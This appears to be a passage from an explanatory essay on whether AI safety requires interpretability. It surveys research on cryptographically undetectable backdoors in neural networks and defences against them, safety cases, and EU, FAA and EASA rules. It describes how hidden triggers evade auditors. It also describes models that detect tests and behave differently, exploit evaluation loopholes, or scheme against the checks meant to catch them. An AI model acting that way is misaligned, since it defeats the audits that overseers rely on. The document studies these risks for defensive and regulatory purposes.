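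*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five proofs that safe AI is impossible. One is meant to show that safe policies have "measure zero", so that choosing weights at random would never produce a safe policy. The proof relies on the claim that a tiny change to the weights can always make a safe policy unsafe, which is true only of policies at the edge of safety. The drone policy u = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5) had to keep u above −0.25, and its lowest value is 0. Any sufficiently small change to its weights leaves it safe, so safe policies occupy a nonzero volume of weight space. In Yao's experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met a 1% limit on hazards.

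Another of Yao's proofs assumes that only one behaviour is safe, but a drone with two safe moves in each of 50 cells has 2⁵⁰ safe policies, about 10¹⁵. Yao also proves that verification is hard in the worst case, which is consistent with many successful proofs about particular networks.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects results of this kind, including Yao's. One of them shows that verifying even simple properties of an idealised transformer can take exponentially growing memory. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that engineers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but still claims that no general procedure can certify alignment in open-ended use. Großmann also argues that human values are contested and change over time, a specification problem that access to the network would not solve.

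### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

Cryptography limits what can be guaranteed about fixed, finite networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the network's decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

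Their strongest result concerns networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts only how the network combines that layer's outputs. The dishonest company follows this procedure exactly, except that it draws the random weights from a rigged source. If we plot each neuron's weights as a point in a space with many dimensions, honest weights form a shapeless cloud. The rigged weights look like the same cloud from almost every angle, but along one secret direction they fall into evenly spaced sheets. Shifting an input slightly in that direction affects all the neurons together and reverses the network's answer.

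An auditor who reads every weight sees numbers that look random, as they would in an honest network. To notice the rigged layers, the auditor would have to find the secret direction among too many possibilities to search. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method of telling rigged networks from honest ones would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. If they are, the backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training.

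An explanation of the network wouldn't help either, because no part of the network checks for the key. A correct explanation would describe random features followed by a weighted sum, and the same explanation would be correct for an honestly trained network.

This limit differs from Rice's theorem because a program could answer the question, given enough time. But a fast verifier would break the cryptographic assumption. If it could quickly prove that no slight change to the input reverses an honest network's decisions, it could distinguish honest networks from rigged ones, for which no such proof exists.

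The result covers a restricted class of networks. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, based on a different hard problem. Engineers usually train every layer, which would alter the rigged numbers, and the paper leaves open whether these backdoors would survive that training. A customer who knows the training procedure could supply the random numbers and check that the company used them.

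Goldwasser and colleagues' other main construction works for any network but is easier to spot. Its backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which, like the trapdoor trigger described earlier, can only be made with a secret key. Even someone with the complete code can't forge a signature, but reverse-engineering the network might expose the signature check, so interpretability could reveal a backdoor that testing could not.

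### From theory to working networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to hide a backdoor in a network trained by any method, provided the supplier then obfuscates it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand, and companies might use it to protect trade secrets. The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful form that is still impractical, and the researchers describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A customer could also refuse to accept an obfuscated network.

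*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the 2022 random-feature construction with ordinary numerical software. The backdoor worked, and six statistical tests found no significant difference between rigged and honest networks. These tests are much weaker evidence than the 2022 proof of undetectability, which covers every efficient detection method. However, that proof is about what happens as networks grow, and nobody has shown that the underlying problem is hard at the small sizes used in the 2026 paper.

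*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to common image classifiers, including vision transformers. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. However, the proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the clean one with random noise added. An auditor with the original weights could detect the change by comparing the files. The backdoored networks were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which could alert a customer who knew what accuracy to expect.

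These networks are all classifiers, but a policy that chooses between two actions is also a classifier, so a supplier could in principle plant a backdoor in one in the same way. Reading the weights therefore can't guarantee that the policy has no backdoor, however good the tools become, because interpretability researchers also have limited computing time. A shield would still prevent a collision, as long as the attacker couldn't also deceive the shield's sensors.

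### Defences that do not require finding the backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a user can sometimes disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. The user adds random noise to each input several times and averages the network's answers, so that a slight change to the input can no longer have a large effect. This works only if there is a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. If the attacker can make larger changes, the user has to add more noise, which may make the network useless.

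Another approach is to look for the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on one randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else. A defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it was given. A defender with unlimited computing time can usually win if the alteration affects few enough inputs. A defender with limited time can also win for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can protect every function that a reasonably sized circuit can compute.

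For decision trees with random yes-or-no inputs, the defender only has to check how many tests the input passed through. A tree with 1,000 endpoints sends fewer than one random input in a million to an endpoint 30 or more tests deep. A backdoor that affects extremely few inputs almost always has to sit at an endpoint this deep, so the defender raises an alarm whenever an input reaches one. Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the tree reached its answer. They would like similar defences for neural networks but have few examples.

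### Could ordinary training hide a trigger?

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce one of these cryptographic constructions, but it might still produce a trigger that is hard to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a planted backdoor with an agent that learns to behave well in training and badly when it sees signs that training is over. Researchers already struggle to understand most trained networks, so such a trigger could be hard to find even if nobody hid it.

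A trigger that an agent develops by accident would have to be something it can recognise during normal use, such as real customers or live payments. The network must detect those signs somehow, so researchers can look for where it does so, and testers can try to imitate the signs. A planted backdoor can instead respond only to a key that never occurs by chance. Accidental triggers therefore seem easier to find, but finding them isn't guaranteed, because the agent might rely on a combination of signs that testers wouldn't think to imitate.

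The theory of planted backdoors may also make some defences look better than they are. Christiano and colleagues' general defence trains new models on the suspect model's answers and checks whether they agree with it. The defence works in the game because the trigger is random. If ordinary training made the suspect model deceptive, the new models might become deceptive for the same reason.

Developers have one advantage over the bank because they can record the whole training process. In Christiano and colleagues' cryptographic construction, a defender who saw the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. ARC suggests that training records might similarly reveal a trigger hidden in the finished weights, but nobody has yet proved that they would.

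## What do regulators and builders of deployed systems require?

Builders and regulators mostly require evidence that a learned system performs well and a way to limit or stop it. When they ask for an explanation, they usually want the system's outputs and limits explained to the people who operate it. Engineers can often do that without knowing how the network works inside.

### Three learned controllers

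In 2018, Google announced that a learned controller was running the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the controller picked the most efficient settings that met a list of safety constraints. The local control system checked these against its own limits before applying them, and operators could return to ordinary rule-based control at any time. These safeguards act on the chosen settings, so they work even if nobody can interpret the networks. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%, and a reinforcement learning controller later saved about 9% and 13% in trials at two commercial sites.

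In 2022 and 2023, the US Air Force and the military research agency DARPA let machine-learning agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, including in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Pilots on board could switch the agents off, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging but weak statistical evidence of safety. If one unchanged agent had made all 21 test flights without needing a pilot to intervene, testers could be 95% confident only that it would need intervention on fewer than about 13% of flights. In fact, the engineers kept changing the software between flights.

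Explanation has a larger role in air traffic control, where people work alongside the system. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages Britain's en route air traffic. The agent learned to direct aircraft in a simulation of the London control centre that draws on data from more than 20 million flights. Explainability is the goal of the project's assurance case. A human controller might need an explanation to decide when to overrule such an agent, but a separate program could check whether two aircraft were getting too close without one.

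### Where an explanation fits in a safety case

Engineers often combine such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, and proposes them for the most advanced AI systems.

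Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outline a safety case for an agent that keeps learning after deployment. Its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, which means little until someone defines the system, its environment and what counts as acceptable. Four further claims support it:

- The system's current configuration is safe.
- When the system changes its behaviour in response to rewards, it introduces no new hazard.
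- If it can't change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- It remains safe in that state.

None of these claims requires an explanation of the agent, although engineers might use an explanation as evidence for the first two. Bragg and Habli pose as an open challenge how a learning system could update its own safety case and explain its choices. They also warn that too many constraints can make a system less safe overall, because they may prevent an agent from discovering ways to reduce risk that its designers didn't foresee.

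A safety case for the delivery drone might include these claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | Would an explanation of the network help? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone never hits a mapped building | Proof for the shield | No, because the proof covers every policy |
| The wind stays within the model's limits | Weather records | No, because the claim is about the weather |
| The drone rarely runs out of battery | Test flights | Yes, if the drone moves to a city where nobody has tested it |
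| A probe raises an alarm when the camera misleads the agent | Known camera failures | Yes, if it shows that the probe would also detect other failures |

In the last two rows, engineers have evidence from some conditions and want to apply it to others. An explanation could justify that step, but they would first have to show that the explanation is correct.

### Safety cases for highly capable agents

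A safety case also becomes less reliable if the agent can influence the evidence. For example, the accounts agent's auditors may rely on records the agent wrote. *Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* examines language models using a theory of agents that are part of the environment they reason about, whereas classical theories place the agent outside it. The author doubts that anyone can give strong assurances about a system that wasn't designed to be formally verifiable, or that anyone could develop such assurances in time to introduce advanced AI safely.

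*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved research problem and describes one plan for solving it. Developers would build AI agents that can do safety research, and would confirm that the agents aren't scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals). They would then use these agents to build a safety case for each new generation, and give them primary responsibility for the research once they outperformed people at all the relevant tasks.

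The plan depends on the early check for scheming, which test records alone can't provide if the agents recognise tests. Later safety cases could also inherit earlier mistakes. If each of ten successive cases had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 40%. But the errors might not be independent, because a scheming agent that passed one check could help to design the next.

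### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The regulation cites delays in technical standards as one reason.

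In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy the system achieved in testing and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

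Under Article 14, the provider must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it in a safe state, and remain aware of the human tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For a drone operator, a clear display, good training and a stop button could meet much of this requirement. The operator can stop the drone without any explanation of its network, but still has to know when to do so.

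Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but not an explanation. It allows providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, which could include a shield or a Simplex controller. Providers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which is a particular concern in reinforcement learning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

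Many robots will fall under different rules, because the 2026 regulation moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main requirements and into the EU's separate machinery law. The Commission must add corresponding health and safety requirements to that law, to apply by August 2028. The regulation also clarifies that a program that only optimises performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. A learned cooling controller might therefore not count as one, but a system meant to prevent a robot from hitting workers would.

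### Aviation

Aviation regulators have traditionally relied on explanations of a system's design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a system. Engineers start with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and component, and show how each requirement serves those above it. They can't do this for a neural network, because nobody can trace thousands of weights back to particular requirements. They also struggle to list the ways it might fail, because some abnormal behaviour may be impossible to identify in advance.

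The FAA proposes to assure the safety of learned systems without waiting for interpretability. Its existing rules require aircraft designers to show that equipment performs its intended function and that the risk from failures is acceptably low. The agency expects these rules to be adequate for systems that stay fixed after training, but it wants new methods for demonstrating compliance. It suggests extensive stress testing of the component, the system and the aircraft, and possibly formal methods. Each new version must go through safety assurance again. Systems that keep learning in flight remain a research topic and may need new regulations.

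The agency plans to gain experience with low-risk uses first, such as small drones and experimental aircraft. It also wants pilots to understand a system's modes, normal operation and malfunctions. Pilots can learn how the equipment behaves in these respects without studying its weights. The approach is still developing, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

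In a paper for a September 2026 conference, Europe's aviation regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), called for evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions. It also called for information that lets users, organisations and authorities understand the system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. It said the amount of explanation should suit the safety risk and the context.

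EASA also accepts that independent checks can reduce what engineers must show about the system itself. An AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if the organisation fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without checking it, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. Shields are based on the same reasoning, although EASA's statement concerns tools and does not exempt aircraft controllers.

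Most of the European framework is still a proposal. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act. A second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In June 2026, EASA released a draft for comment that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning.

| Source of the requirement | Status in December 2026 | Evidence of performance? | What must people be able to understand? | Who needs to understand it? |
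|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Not yet applicable | Yes | Outputs and limits | Organisations using the system |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not yet applicable | Not its main concern | Abilities, limits and outputs | People overseeing the system |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not yet applicable | Yes | No explanation required | Nobody specified |
| FAA roadmap | Published plan | Yes | Modes, operation and malfunctions | Pilots |
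| EASA framework | Mostly proposed | Yes | Function, limits, assumptions and outputs | Users, organisations and authorities |

None of these texts makes a complete account of the network's internal algorithm a general condition of safety.

### Claims that the available evidence can't support

Seth and Sankarapu argue that some newer laws and guidelines call for evidence that behavioural tests can't supply, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objective. They compare the access that each document implicitly requires with the access that independent evaluators routinely get, and call the difference the "audit gap". They find a gap in all seven of the main documents they examine. California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI, fares worst in their comparison. They say it kept the claims about catastrophic risk from an earlier, vetoed bill but dropped that bill's requirement for third-party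 safety determinations.

They also criticise the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, because it sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be. A company could provide a picture highlighting the parts of an input that seemed to matter, without showing that the picture reflects how the network reached its answer.

The size of the gap depends on how Seth and Sankarapu read the law. Articles 13 to 15 don't mention hidden objectives, and a court might decide that Article 14 requires only a practical understanding of outputs. But their argument still applies whenever a company or regulator claims that a model has no hidden objective. They recommend limiting the weight that legal texts give to behavioural evidence, and adding internal evidence to the voluntary tests that outside evaluators already run before a model's release. This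 evidence would include probes, experiments that replace part of a network's activity, and comparisons of the network before and after training. These methods are still immature, so nobody could currently comply with a law that required proof of honest goals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". Unlike aircraft designers, who can work towards a stated failure rate, developers of general-purpose models usually have no comparable figure for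 the risk of losing control of a model.

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out in 2025 that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. That year, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, though most such measures remain voluntary.

### Has reliability evidence been enough elsewhere?

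People have long relied on other technologies without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. Researchers still debate exactly how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Regulators can approve a drug based on clinical trials even if nobody knows its mechanism. Airlines judge pilots by their training, tests and flying records, without examining their brains. By this argument, requiring an explanation of a neural network sets a higher standard than society applies elsewhere, and could delay systems that would save lives.

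The comparison with drug trials works well for a cooling controller or a driverless car, as long as people can count the failures and conditions stay similar. But drug trials can miss rare side effects, so regulators keep monitoring medicines after approval and can withdraw them. Relying on later monitoring is acceptable when early failures are limited and people notice them. It protects much less against a failure that is catastrophic the first time, or a report that nobody realises is misleading.

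A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do, so good test results are weaker evidence about a model than about a drug. Human pilots can also behave differently when an examiner is watching, but airlines have long experience of how pilots with similar training fly afterwards. A developer may replace a model within months, which leaves little time to gain comparable experience.
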